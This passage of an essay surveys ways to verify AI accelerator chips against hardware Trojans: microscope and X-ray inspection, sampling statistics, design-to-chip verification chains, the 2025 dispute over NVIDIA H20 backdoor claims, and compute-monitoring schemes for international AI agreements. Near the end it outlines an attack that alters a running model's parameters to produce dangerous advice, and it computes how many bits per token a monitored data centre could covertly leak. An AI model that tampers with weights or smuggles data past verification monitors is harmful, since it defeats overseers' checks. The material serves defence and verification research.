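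A multi-beam microscope scans with many electron beams at once. With 61 beams, each as fast as the single beam in the 2023 study, one instrument would need about 500 hours. Sample preparation would take just as long, and the number of false alarms would stay the same.

Imaging a second chip can reduce the alarms. Dust rarely lands on the same cell twice, whereas a change to the masks is in the same place on both chips. At 28 nm density, the die would have about 1.2 billion cells. If false alarms were independent, the number of cells that raise one on both chips would be:

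1.2 billion × (1 / 4,000)² ≈ 75

The real number would be higher, because dust and debris caused less than a third of the false alarms in the 2023 study, and some of the other causes could recur on every chip. This shortcut also discards any alteration present in only one of the two chips.

The laboratory could instead image only the most sensitive blocks, such as the security processor and the memory controllers. Imaging ten square millimetres would take 16 days on one microscope and raise about 3,700 alarms. An attacker who expected this would put the Trojan elsewhere, for example next to a wire that carries model parameters between two ordinary processors. Choosing the blocks at random after delivery prevents the attacker from knowing which ones to avoid, but inspecting a random tenth of the die has about a one in ten chance of covering a small Trojan.

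### Seeing through the layers

X-rays penetrate much further into a chip than electrons do, so they can image the wiring and the transistors without removing the layers one by one. The difficulty is resolution, since no X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show such small structures. Ptychography replaces the lens with computation:

1. Shine a coherent X-ray beam, whose waves are in step, at one spot on the sample. A detector records the diffraction pattern, the pattern of bright and dark areas that the scattered waves produce.
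2. Move the sample by less than the width of the beam and record another pattern. Repeat this until the overlapping spots cover the area.
3. Use software to find an image that fits all the patterns. Because of the overlap, each part of the image has to fit several of them.
4. Turn the sample, repeat the scan and combine the images from all angles into a three-dimensional model.

Levi and Aeppli (2022), in *The Naked Chip*, describe how their team bought a 22 nm Intel processor for about $50, cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide and mapped its copper wiring this way at the Swiss Light Source, a ring-shaped particle accelerator (a synchrotron) whose electrons emit very bright X-rays. The map, published in 2017, had a resolution of about 15 nanometres.

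The resolution then hardly improved for years. According to EPFL's *X-ray world record*, the cause was a wobbling beam, which the team discovered when shorter exposures produced sharper patterns. A single short exposure collects too little light, so the researchers took many at each spot, grouped those with the beam in the same position, and added up each group. In 2024 they reported a resolution of 4 nanometres on a commercial chip from the 7 nm generation, enough to study individual transistors. They collected 14,000 resolution elements per second, 170 times as many as before.

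The sample was a piece of the chip less than 5 micrometres across, and Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that data collection took 40 hours. These figures are consistent with a rate of 14,000 elements per second. At that rate, 40 hours of imaging covers 2 billion cubes, each 4 nanometres wide, with a total volume of 129 cubic micrometres. That is about the volume of a cylinder 5 micrometres wide and 6.6 micrometres high.

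### From micrometres to a die

To estimate the time for a larger area, assume that the transistors and wiring of interest form a stack 5 micrometres thick, and that the examiner wants all of it in 4-nanometre cubes. One square millimetre then contains:

(10⁶ nm)² × 5,000 nm / (4 nm)³ ≈ 7.8 × 10¹³ cubes

At 14,000 cubes per second, this takes 5.6 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 180 years. The whole H100 die would take 144,000 years.

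Coarser images are much faster to take. For larger areas, Levi and Aeppli's team developed laminography, in which the chip lies at an angle to the beam and turns about the axis perpendicular to its surface. X-rays at the Swiss source penetrate only about 30 micrometres, so they cannot cross a chip 10 millimetres wide from edge to edge, but they can cross a thin chip at a slant. On 16 nm chips, scanning a 0.3-millimetre square at 500-nanometre resolution took 30 hours, and scanning an area 40 micrometres wide at 19-nanometre resolution took 60 hours. As a test, the researchers put a small flaw into the design file, and it was obvious when they compared the file with the X-ray image.

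Brighter X-ray sources should shorten these times. Physics Today reports that an upgrade of the Swiss source could in theory cut the 40 hours to one. Levi and Aeppli hoped that better synchrotrons and optics together would one day deliver 10,000 times as many X-rays. The table assumes that scanning speeds up by the same factor and treats the 40-micrometre area as a square.

| Scan | Resolution | One square millimetre | 814 mm² die | Die, 40 times faster | Die, 10,000 times faster |
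|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse laminography | 500 nm | 14 days | 31 years | 9 months | 27 hours |
| Fine laminography | 19 nm | 4.3 years | 3,500 years | 87 years | 4 months |
| 2024 method | 4 nm | 180 years | 144,000 years | 3,600 years | 14 years |

In 2022 Levi and Aeppli expected improvements over the next few years to make it possible to map entire chips within hours. Even with the full 10,000-fold improvement, only the coarse 500-nanometre scan comes close to that time for a die this large, and it can't separate wires that are tens of nanometres apart.

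### What has improved since 2024

More X-rays help only if the rest of the instrument is fast enough to use them. In *Unlocking the potential of ptychographic imaging with upgraded coherent sources* (2024), Deng, Jiang and colleagues used a detector that records 20,000 images per second and moved the sample at 4 millimetres per second. Working at the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago, they scanned particles of battery material about 10 micrometres wide in three dimensions in a few minutes. A square millimetre of the 5-micrometre stack has the same volume as 5,000 cubes of that width, so scanning it would take about 17 days at five minutes per cube. This is encouraging, but the team scanned battery particles rather than chips, and their summary gives no resolution to compare with the 4 nanometres.

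Scanning also wastes time between exposures. In *Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography*, Wirtensohn, Flenner and colleagues (2026) rotated the sample continuously instead of stopping at each angle, which cut this overhead by a factor of 11. They designed the system mainly for biological research.

The Swiss upgrade has not yet delivered the expected gain for chips. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, January 2026) describes new optics and a fast shutter to cope with the stronger beam. But the Paul Scherrer Institute, which runs the source, says on the experimental station's web page that it has postponed installing the mirrors, is still commissioning the station and has not yet been able to establish its performance.

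Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, who set the 2024 record, also acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that X-ray methods lack the throughput for large-scale chip inspection. They plan to use the fact that chips are made of flat layers, which should let them collect less data and expose the chip to a lower dose of damaging radiation.

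Software can help find a particular block. MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) reports that an AI agent at Argonne National Laboratory steered an X-ray microscope using live images and located the boundary between two regions of a chip. This could save time for an examiner who wants to inspect the security processor, but someone looking for a Trojan doesn't know what to tell the agent to find.

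Preparing a chip for X-ray imaging can also damage it, even though the technique is called "non-destructive". The 2017 and 2024 samples were pieces cut out of chips. *BeST* (2026) tests a new reconstruction method on a 40 nm microcontroller at a synchrotron in Hamburg. The researchers exposed the die and thinned it from the back before the scan. An unthinned die is several hundred micrometres thick, far more than the 30 micrometres that the Swiss beam can penetrate. An accelerator prepared this way would lose its package and most of its silicon, so it is unlikely to return to service.

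### X-rays without a synchrotron

Few inspectors have a synchrotron, so laboratory instruments matter too. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, built an X-ray instrument from a scanning electron microscope, which they describe in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). The electron beam hits a thin platinum film on the back of the sample, producing X-rays from a spot less than 100 nanometres wide. The X-rays pass through the circuit and spread out on the way to a detector 256 millimetres away. This spreading enlarges the circuit's shadow about 25,000 times.

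The instrument imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over ten hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. With a previous detector, the same region had taken more than 200 hours and yielded a fortieth as many X-ray photons. Fonseca and colleagues found that less than two hours of the new data would have been enough. The scan covered roughly 25 by 10 micrometres. At two hours per patch of that size, a square millimetre would take 11 months and an H100-sized die about 740 years. The researchers had also thinned the sample to six circuit layers and 8.6 micrometres of silicon. The faster scan is impressive progress for the instrument's intended use, which is finding faults in small regions.

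Commercial X-ray microscopes can examine a whole package, but at a much coarser scale. Mynavi News' *JFEテクノリサーチ、空間分解能0.40μmの3次元X線顕微鏡による非破壊解析サービスを開始* (2026) describes a service that the Japanese company JFE Techno-Research launched in August 2026. It accepts samples up to 300 millimetres across without cutting them, and its sharper mode resolves 0.40 micrometres. On a processor package 40 millimetres wide, the company could see wiring no more than 2 micrometres wide where one die joins another. A scan like this should reveal an extra die or a missing connection in an accelerator package, but it would not show a swapped cell. The package might still be usable afterwards.

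Chip factories may soon have finer X-ray tools. Techzine's *ASML spinout Invisix raises €20 million to inspect chips using X-ray technology* describes a start-up whose laser-driven instrument measures three-dimensional structures during manufacture. The technology has already measured gate-all-around transistors, but the company has yet to build its first production system. The foundry would own the instrument, which is a problem if the foundry itself is under suspicion.

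### How many chips to destroy

As long as detailed inspection destroys the chip, a buyer can examine only a sample. Suppose that a fraction f of a shipment is altered and that inspection recognises an altered chip with probability d. A randomly chosen chip then exposes the alteration with probability fd. If the shipment is much larger than the sample, the probability that at least one of n chips exposes it is:

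P = 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

The table gives the number of chips needed for a 95% chance of detection.

| Share of chips altered | Inspection catches every altered chip (d = 1) | Inspection catches half (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Inspection works best for detecting a change to the masks (the first row), where one thorough examination could be enough. Detecting a change to only a small fraction of chips takes far more work. Imaging the cells of 299 H100-sized dies at the 28 nm rate would take 9 million microscope-hours, or about ten years for a hundred microscopes.

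The second column also assumes that inspection misses altered chips independently. That assumption is reasonable if the misses come from dust, since a cell that dust hides on one chip is probably visible on the next. But if the attacker swaps two look-alike cells, inspection from the back misses the swap on every chip. For that attack d is close to zero, so destroying more chips to inspect them doesn't help.

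In a small shipment, the required sample is a little smaller but a much larger share of the shipment. If ten chips out of 1,000 are altered, the buyer has to destroy 258 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### A few targeted chips

An attacker may need only a few altered chips in the right data centre. If one chip in a shipment of 10,000 is altered, destroying 299 gives a 3% chance of finding it, and raising the chance to 95% would require destroying 9,500. If five chips are altered, destroying 299 gives a 14% chance of finding at least one.

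If all 299 samples match the layout and d is 1, the buyer can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the shipment is altered, but a shipment of 10,000 chips could still contain dozens of altered ones. The probability that the whole shipment is clean also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, so a clean sample doesn't make it 95%.

Laboratory examination destroys the chips, so the buyer has only statistical evidence about the ones that are installed. Power and emission measurements could in principle be used to compare the installed chips with the destroyed ones, which would serve as golden references, but normal variation between large chips hides a small Trojan. A non-destructive scan of each installed chip would remove the problem, so X-ray methods still attract interest even though they are slow.

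### Keeping track of the chips

The sampling formula applies only if the samples are a random selection of the chips that later go into the servers. If the maker chooses the samples, or learns in advance which ones the buyer will take, it can make sure they are clean. Anyone who can get into the warehouse after the sampling can replace good chips with altered ones. The buyer therefore has to choose the samples after delivery, and someone trustworthy has to guard the rest until installation.

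Custody also matters before manufacture. Dorschel and colleagues recommend authenticated layout files, strict access controls and traceable change logs as the baseline, because these reduce the opportunities for tampering before anyone has to inspect a chip.

The most concrete proposal for a whole shipment comes from a set of workshop notes on the forum of Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* considers operators who have to convince outsiders that their security hardware is sound. An operator can't do this by buying spare chips and testing them, because the operator may be colluding with the manufacturer. The notes sketch this procedure:

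1. Register every chip in the batch in a public record.
2. Choose the chips to destroy with a random number that anyone can verify.
3. Publish the results of the analysis.
4. Assign the remaining chips to buyers with another random draw.

The last step is a good defence against targeting. An altered chip may still reach somebody, but the manufacturer can't choose whom. The notes also suggest letting whistleblowers nominate chips for analysis if they put down a deposit.

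One problem is proving which chip the laboratory destroyed. A chip normally identifies itself with a secret key, which it can't do after being taken apart. A dishonest laboratory could examine a different chip, or report a Trojan that doesn't exist, and nobody could check afterwards. The notes mention hardware watermarks, stopping the analysis halfway to preserve evidence, and doing the work in public, like a vote recount, but they don't give a finished protocol.

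### Testing the inspectors

A laboratory could report no Trojans without having looked carefully. The workshop notes propose adding some deliberately altered chips to the batch. Before the analysis, the manufacturer publishes a cryptographic commitment that fixes the list of altered chips without revealing it. The manufacturer reveals the list after the laboratory reports its results.

Such a test also estimates d. If the laboratory finds all of 20 planted chips, d is at least 86% with 95% confidence, because a laboratory with a lower d would find all 20 less than 5% of the time. If d is 86%, detecting an alteration present in 1% of chips takes 347 samples instead of 299.

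The notes do not resolve cases where the laboratory's findings differ from the manufacturer's list. If the laboratory misses a chip on the list, it may have been careless, or the manufacturer may have listed a chip that was never altered. If it flags a chip that is not on the list, it may have found a real Trojan or made a false accusation. The manufacturer also has to cooperate and produce chips with working alterations, which creates a new opportunity for an attack.

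The 2023 experiment suggests a cheaper version. A third party could plant changes in the layout file, as Moos did, and have the laboratory compare ordinary chips with it. Nobody would have to manufacture a Trojan, and a laboratory that wanted to hide a real mismatch would risk hiding a planted one. The third party would have to keep the list of changes and the original file away from the laboratory.

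In either version, the estimate of d applies only to the kinds of change that someone planted. For example, catching every one of the 2023 changes would be no evidence that the laboratory could catch a swap between look-alike cells.

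## Can the methods be combined when buyer and maker distrust each other?

Each method checks one stage of a chip's life. A buyer can join them into a chain, using what each check approves as the reference for the next. The buyer proves that the RTL has a desired property, shows that the netlist is equivalent to the RTL, and continues down to the firmware on the delivered chip. If every link holds, the chip in the server has the property proved for the RTL.

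The chain can only carry properties about bits and clock ticks, so the buyer still has to measure physical leaks on the finished chip.

### Six links

| Link | Method | What the buyer still assumes | What the maker has to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL has the wanted properties | Formal proof | The properties cover everything that matters | RTL, including licensed blocks |
| Netlist matches RTL | Equivalence checking | The checker is sound | Netlist |
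| Layout matches netlist | Software comparison | The cell library describes the cells truthfully, and nobody has added analogue circuits | Full layout and the foundry's cell library |
| Sampled chips match layout | Delayering and SEM imaging | Nobody has used look-alike cells or changed the doping | The foundry's list of adjustments to the layout |
| Delivered chips match the samples | Random selection after delivery, then guarded storage | The attacker has not altered just a few chips | Serial numbers and shipping records |
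| Chips run approved firmware | Attestation against the buyer's own measurements | The chip's signing key is secret | Firmware source code, and control over updates |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research institute RAND, uses the term hardware design attestation for checking that a scanned chip matches its source code. This requires three links in the table, from the RTL to the sampled chips. A buyer could instead rerun the maker's synthesis and layout software and compare the results. But Baker and colleagues point out that the software may produce a different result each time, and that designing a modern chip uses 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Equivalence checking avoids the first problem because it only requires the two designs to behave identically.

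The firmware link depends on the chip's first program, which is often fixed in read-only memory on the die and measures the next program before starting it. If the first program is malicious, it could report whatever measurement the buyer expects, so Baker and colleagues suggest imaging the memory that holds it. The buyer can't rely on the maker's reference measurements for later firmware, but the two parties could produce them together by emulating a correct start-up. The buyer also has to revoke the maker's authority to sign updates, or the chip will still accept anything the maker signs.

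The chance of an error grows with each link in the chain. If each of the six links has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%.

### The chain for a small security block

The small processor that Hickey and a group of AI agents designed has much of such a chain. Equivalence checkers matched the parts that the Lean kernel had checked to the RTL that the design tools read, and matched that RTL to the netlist. A further comparison found all 288 flip-flops from the proved parts in the finished layout and misidentified none. It also confirmed that the synthesis software had removed a fourth arithmetic unit, which was harmless because the design kept that unit permanently switched off.

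Hickey then revised the design before sending it to the factory and has not yet repeated the comparison on the new layout, so the comparison covers the earlier version but not the chip that the factory will make.

Suppose a buyer wants to check an accelerator's security processor, a block of 100,000 cells. Proofs are realistic at this size, since solvers have proved leakage properties of small processors such as Ibex in minutes. If the block used an open-source design such as OpenTitan's, the maker could also disclose it without revealing much that is secret.

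Imaging is also manageable. At the density of the 28 nm chip in Puschner and colleagues' experiment, the block would cover 0.066 square millimetres, and photographing its cells at the speed they achieved would take about two and a half hours. Dorschel and colleagues' improved software would raise about seven false alarms. If each of 15 metal layers takes as long as the cells, imaging the whole block would take 40 hours. Photographing just the cells on 299 sampled chips, enough to detect an alteration present in 1% of a large shipment, would occupy one microscope for a month.

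The difficulty is the block's connection to the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that a verified security block could be a decoy that the rest of the chip doesn't use. Suppose the block is meant to release the main processor from reset by outputting 1 when the firmware's signature is valid. An OR gate outside the block could combine that output with a second signal that releases the processor even when the signature is invalid. The block would pass every check, but the chip would still run unapproved firmware.

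To rule this out, the buyer has to prove that the processor can start only with the block's permission. This requires the RTL of every circuit that can affect the reset signal, and those circuits also have to go through the rest of the chain. If the block is also supposed to protect data in memory, the same applies to every circuit that can read that memory. According to Baker and colleagues, leading AI chips make this harder because they lack a region used only for security. NVIDIA's GPUs instead have a system processor with broader duties.

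### The chain for a whole accelerator

The first step in the chain, proving the design correct, is already a problem for a whole accelerator. Engineers can prove matrix units correct, but nobody has published a proof that covers a complete accelerator with its schedulers, caches and firmware. The first A-QED check on the undivided NVDLA did not finish in 12 hours, and NVDLA is far smaller than a data-centre GPU.

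The maker's engineers routinely carry out the next two links, and a buyer with the files could repeat them on a large cluster. But the files contain the maker's most valuable secrets, along with licensors' blocks and the foundry's cells. *BlindMarket* (2026) presents a way for the buyer and seller of a licensed block to formally verify its RTL without a trusted third party, while the seller keeps the RTL confidential. Earlier two-party methods only simulated the netlist. This could help with the first link, but imaging still requires the layout, which reveals much of what the seller wanted to hide.

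Baker and colleagues think the loss of secrecy may be smaller than it looks, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chipmakers' intellectual property. A buyer can also take a purchased chip apart without permission. These arguments probably won't persuade a maker to hand over everything at once in a form that engineers can read and search.

Imaging is the slowest step. At the rate for a 28 nm chip, one layer of an H100-sized die takes about 30,500 microscope-hours, so the cells and 15 metal layers take 488,000 hours, or 56 years on one microscope. Baker and colleagues suggest using a separate copy of the chip for each layer. With 16 chips and 16 microscopes, imaging takes three and a half years, and many-beam microscopes could shorten it further. The 260,000-beam machines they mention write patterns onto masks and can't image chips. The buyer would also have to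 repeat the process for the other dies in the package, including the memory.

Monitoring the factory could replace some of this work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a processor that would enforce agreed rules on AI hardware. It suggests locking the manufacturing equipment so that it can produce only the agreed design unless a representative of an international body authorises a change. Someone other than the manufacturer would test the chips, and outsiders could earn rewards for finding flaws in the oversight. A foundry could accept this more easily on a production line that makes one small chip than on one that serves many customers.

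### Testing what the microscope misses

Testing and imaging can each catch changes that the other misses. Functional tests miss a Trojan with a rare trigger, but a microscope can show the cells it adds. A rerouted wire doesn't show up in a comparison of cells, but functional tests may catch it if it changes what the circuit computes.

*Golden Gates* (Shi, Vashistha and colleagues, 2019) combines the two methods. The designer adds "golden gate circuits", which help software recognise every type of gate on the chip. The examiner thins the chip from the back and photographs it quickly with an SEM. A built-in test system checks exhaustively for tampering with the golden gate circuits and for changes to the wiring. Shi and colleagues report high accuracy in recognising gates on real SEM images. They aim to match full reverse engineering in a fraction of the time.

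Exhaustive tests are feasible if the designer divides the chip into small enough pieces, with perhaps 24 inputs each rather than 64. A foundry could still defeat an exhaustive test by hiding flip-flops that count to a trigger, but imaging would show them as extra cells.

The designer has to add all this before manufacture, so it can't help a buyer who wants to inspect an existing GPU. It also depends on the designer being honest, so it wouldn't detect a backdoor in the original design.

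### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

A dispute over a designer's backdoor began in 2025. NVIDIA had made the H20, a slower AI chip, to comply with American limits on exports to China. In May, Senator Tom Cotton and others introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Representative Bill Foster said that many chips, including NVIDIA's, already had the technology, according to *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao* on the Vietnamese trade site dientuungdung.vn.

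On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, the regulator cited the American proposals and said US experts had revealed mature technology for tracking NVIDIA's chips and shutting them down remotely. It told NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. According to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*, an account linked to Chinese state television went further and alleged that hardware backdoors made remote shutdown possible.

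NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors, in a reply quoted by Fortune (2025). Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in an early August blog post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a kill switch would help hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found basic flaws. These are good reasons not to build a backdoor, but they are not evidence about the H20's circuits.

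The statement from China's regulator describes no test in which a message switched off an ordinary H20 or made it report its location. One such demonstration could have settled the matter, because other laboratories could have repeated it.

NVIDIA had the harder task of showing that the H20 had no hidden tracking or shutdown function. Taking apart a chip and comparing it with the layout would not have helped, because the layout came from NVIDIA, the company under suspicion. Recording all the traffic from an isolated server could reveal a chip that regularly reports its location, but it could not rule out one that waits for a rare message or is set to stop working on a certain date.

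A narrow version of the chain would have been a more convincing answer. NVIDIA could have disclosed the RTL and firmware of every part that controls power, resets and external connections. Chinese engineers could then have tried to prove that no outside message can stop the chip except through a short list of documented functions, and a laboratory acceptable to both sides could have checked sampled chips against the layout. Even if the proof had succeeded and the chips had matched, the gaps in the table would have remained. NVIDIA would also have had to show part of its design to the regulator of a country with competing chipmakers.

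Both sides would also have needed to agree on what counts as a backdoor. NVIDIA distinguishes hidden hardware controls from optional software features that the user manages. But a function that lets a server's owner shut down a GPU could become a kill switch if somebody else gains access to it. Foster's remark is similarly ambiguous, since a chip may have the technical means to verify its location without any hidden circuit.

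In January 2026, Chinese customs officials blocked shipments of the more powerful H200, although Washington had approved its export. Antena 3's *Peste un milion de comenzi în aer. China blochează cipurile AI H200*, which relays other news reports, says the officials gave no reason. American rules required the chips to travel from Taiwan to a laboratory in the United States for testing before going to China, which allowed the US government to collect a 25% tariff. This complicates the custody link, because a Chinese buyer who suspects Washington would have to account for what happened to the chips in the United States.

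The United States, by contrast, wants to know who ends up with the chips. It later approved sales to several Chinese companies. A New York Times investigation, described in Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*, found no visible activity at the listed address of one of them, New Matrix. Both governments would want better records of where each chip has been, though none of this is evidence that anyone tampered with a chip.

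### A sound chip in an unsound server

Even a complete chain for the accelerator would not make the server trustworthy. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated that an attack on an NVIDIA computing platform could change a model's parameters in memory while the model was running. Scripps News reports that one altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

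The attack goes through other processors that help run or manage the server and can reach its memory, so it does not require a faulty or altered GPU. In the terms of the first section, the attacker changes x by altering the parameters the chip receives. C(x) = f(x) can remain true throughout, because the chip correctly computes the result for those parameters.

The attack works only if the attacker already has access to one of these processors and certain protections are off. NVIDIA said the work showed nothing the industry didn't already know, and that strong memory protections block the attack. Two outside experts who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible. Both judgements can be right, because a known type of attack still works on a badly configured server.

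The buyer therefore has to extend the chain to every processor that can write to the accelerator's memory, and to that processor's firmware and settings. This includes the small management controllers that let administrators update a server even while it is switched off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware of such controllers and nine working exploits.

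### Two plans for rival states

The buyer's problem becomes harder in an international agreement on AI. Suppose two rival states promise not to train or use certain models, and each wants to check the other's data centres. The inspecting state fears that the operator will hide a forbidden computation, while the operator fears that the inspectors will steal its models.

Baker and colleagues argue that states could eventually secure the chips involved. Designers would disclose the relevant parts of the hardware and software, and inspectors would confirm that the disclosures are authentic, test them for vulnerabilities and fix or avoid any they find. The tools would include formal proof and sampled delayering. The security features of current AI chips seem unlikely to be strong enough, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The paper therefore also proposes checks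 from outside the chips, such as network monitors and power meters, and whistleblower programmes. According to the paper, most of the technical problems had received little or no work by early 2025. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research now could reduce the cost and security risks of later agreements.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, would give up on making complex chips that both states trust. Each state would treat any processor it had not made itself as untrusted, even after inspection. The system would work roughly like this:

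1. Optical splitters, which passively divide the light in a fibre, copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers to a monitor.
2. The monitor sends the inspecting state only hashes, short fingerprints of the traffic. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
3. The inspecting state later picks some hashes at random, and the operator brings the matching traffic into an isolated computer room inside the data centre.
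4. Devices trusted by each state check the traffic against the hashes and repeat the computation.
5. The devices compare their results, and only a short answer in an agreed format leaves the room. The operator receives a copy of everything that goes out.

Both states need to trust only simple parts, such as the splitters and one-way links. These contain no logic that could hide a Trojan, and either side could swap one out at short notice and take it to a laboratory. For heavy calculations, a state can use an accelerator it doesn't trust. A small trusted device gives the accelerator the inputs but not the result the operator claimed, so the accelerator can't simply copy it. The device then compares the accelerator's result with the claimed one.

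Redundant checks are more robust than a chain, in which one bad link is enough to ruin the result. If two devices check the same answer and each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 0.01%. This figure holds only if the risks are independent. If the operator's GPU and the repeating GPU contain the same Trojan, they may change the result in the same way, even if the claimed answer is hidden. Cankaya therefore wants devices from different suppliers, with little shared code.

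### How each plan answers the other

Cankaya's main objection to mutually trusted chips is that nobody can prove that a chip has no hidden weakness, such as altered doping. Experience with nuclear arms control, which faced much the same problem, supports the objection. The inspected country feared exposing its weapon secrets, and the inspectors feared a rigged instrument. Researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

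This is a serious problem for the plan to secure whole accelerators, but less so for a small security block or network monitor. Formal proofs also take much less work now than in those efforts, because of AI. That helps mainly with the design links, however, and doesn't make microscope inspection faster or help track shipments. Baker and colleagues draw a more encouraging lesson from nuclear arms control, which is that its human procedures worked. These included escorts for the inspectors and standing commissions where the parties could discuss suspicious findings.

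The redundant system has to infer from outside what the chips are doing, which Baker and colleagues consider imprecise. Monitoring the links between individual GPUs would mean modifying some of the fastest hardware in the server, while monitors further out capture less. At 100 gigabytes per second, one monitor's traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. To address this, Cankaya proposes sending out only hashes and drawing the boundary around a few hundred accelerators, so that most of the fast traffic stays inside. This approach suits running finished models better than training, which may need a boundary around the whole cluster.

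Repeating the computation also has to give the same result, which requires control over the order of floating-point additions. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a system that can accept some mismatches by measuring how much information they could hide. If a permitted computation gives the observed token a probability q, the unexplained information is log₂(1/q) bits. At q = 0.99, this is about 0.0145 bits per token. A data centre that sends out a million tokens per second could hide about 14,500 bits per second, and smuggling out one gigabyte would take more than six days. If nobody checked the tokens and each could be any of 100,000, sending the same gigabyte would take about eight minutes.

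Neither plan covers everything. A redundant system can check what a known data centre computes, but Cankaya leaves the search for secret data centres to other methods. Such a system also would not have settled the H20 dispute, because repeating a GPU's calculations does not protect against a dormant kill switch. In that dispute the buyer suspected the maker, whereas Cankaya's inspectors mainly suspect the operator. A buyer worried about kill switches could spread the risk by using chips from several suppliers, if suitable ones are available.

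The plans overlap. Baker and colleagues also describe clusters in which the inspecting state supplies and guards the computers while the operator controls everything that leaves the room, so the two sides don't have to trust the same chip. Each of Cankaya's small trusted devices still needs a chain of evidence, but only for the state that relies on it. That state can design the device itself, choose the foundry and keep the files secret. This removes most of the disclosure problem, though a country without its own chip industry would have to trust an ally.

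For an agreement in the next few years, the redundant system looks more realistic. Cankaya wants it to work with existing AI hardware and to take weeks or months to deploy, although nobody has yet built and attacked the complete system. It also doesn't have to catch every violation. A state that wants to cheat secretly will be deterred if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, exceeds the expected gain. If that loss would be 100 times the gain, any chance above 1% is enough.

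Deterrence depends on what happens after a mismatch, but an ordinary fault can also cause one. Baker and colleagues propose first asking for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the data centre. Cankaya wants both states to agree on such a procedure in advance, and to limit how many faults they will tolerate. A deliberately triggered fault can leak one bit of secret information, so the number of error reports also needs a limit.
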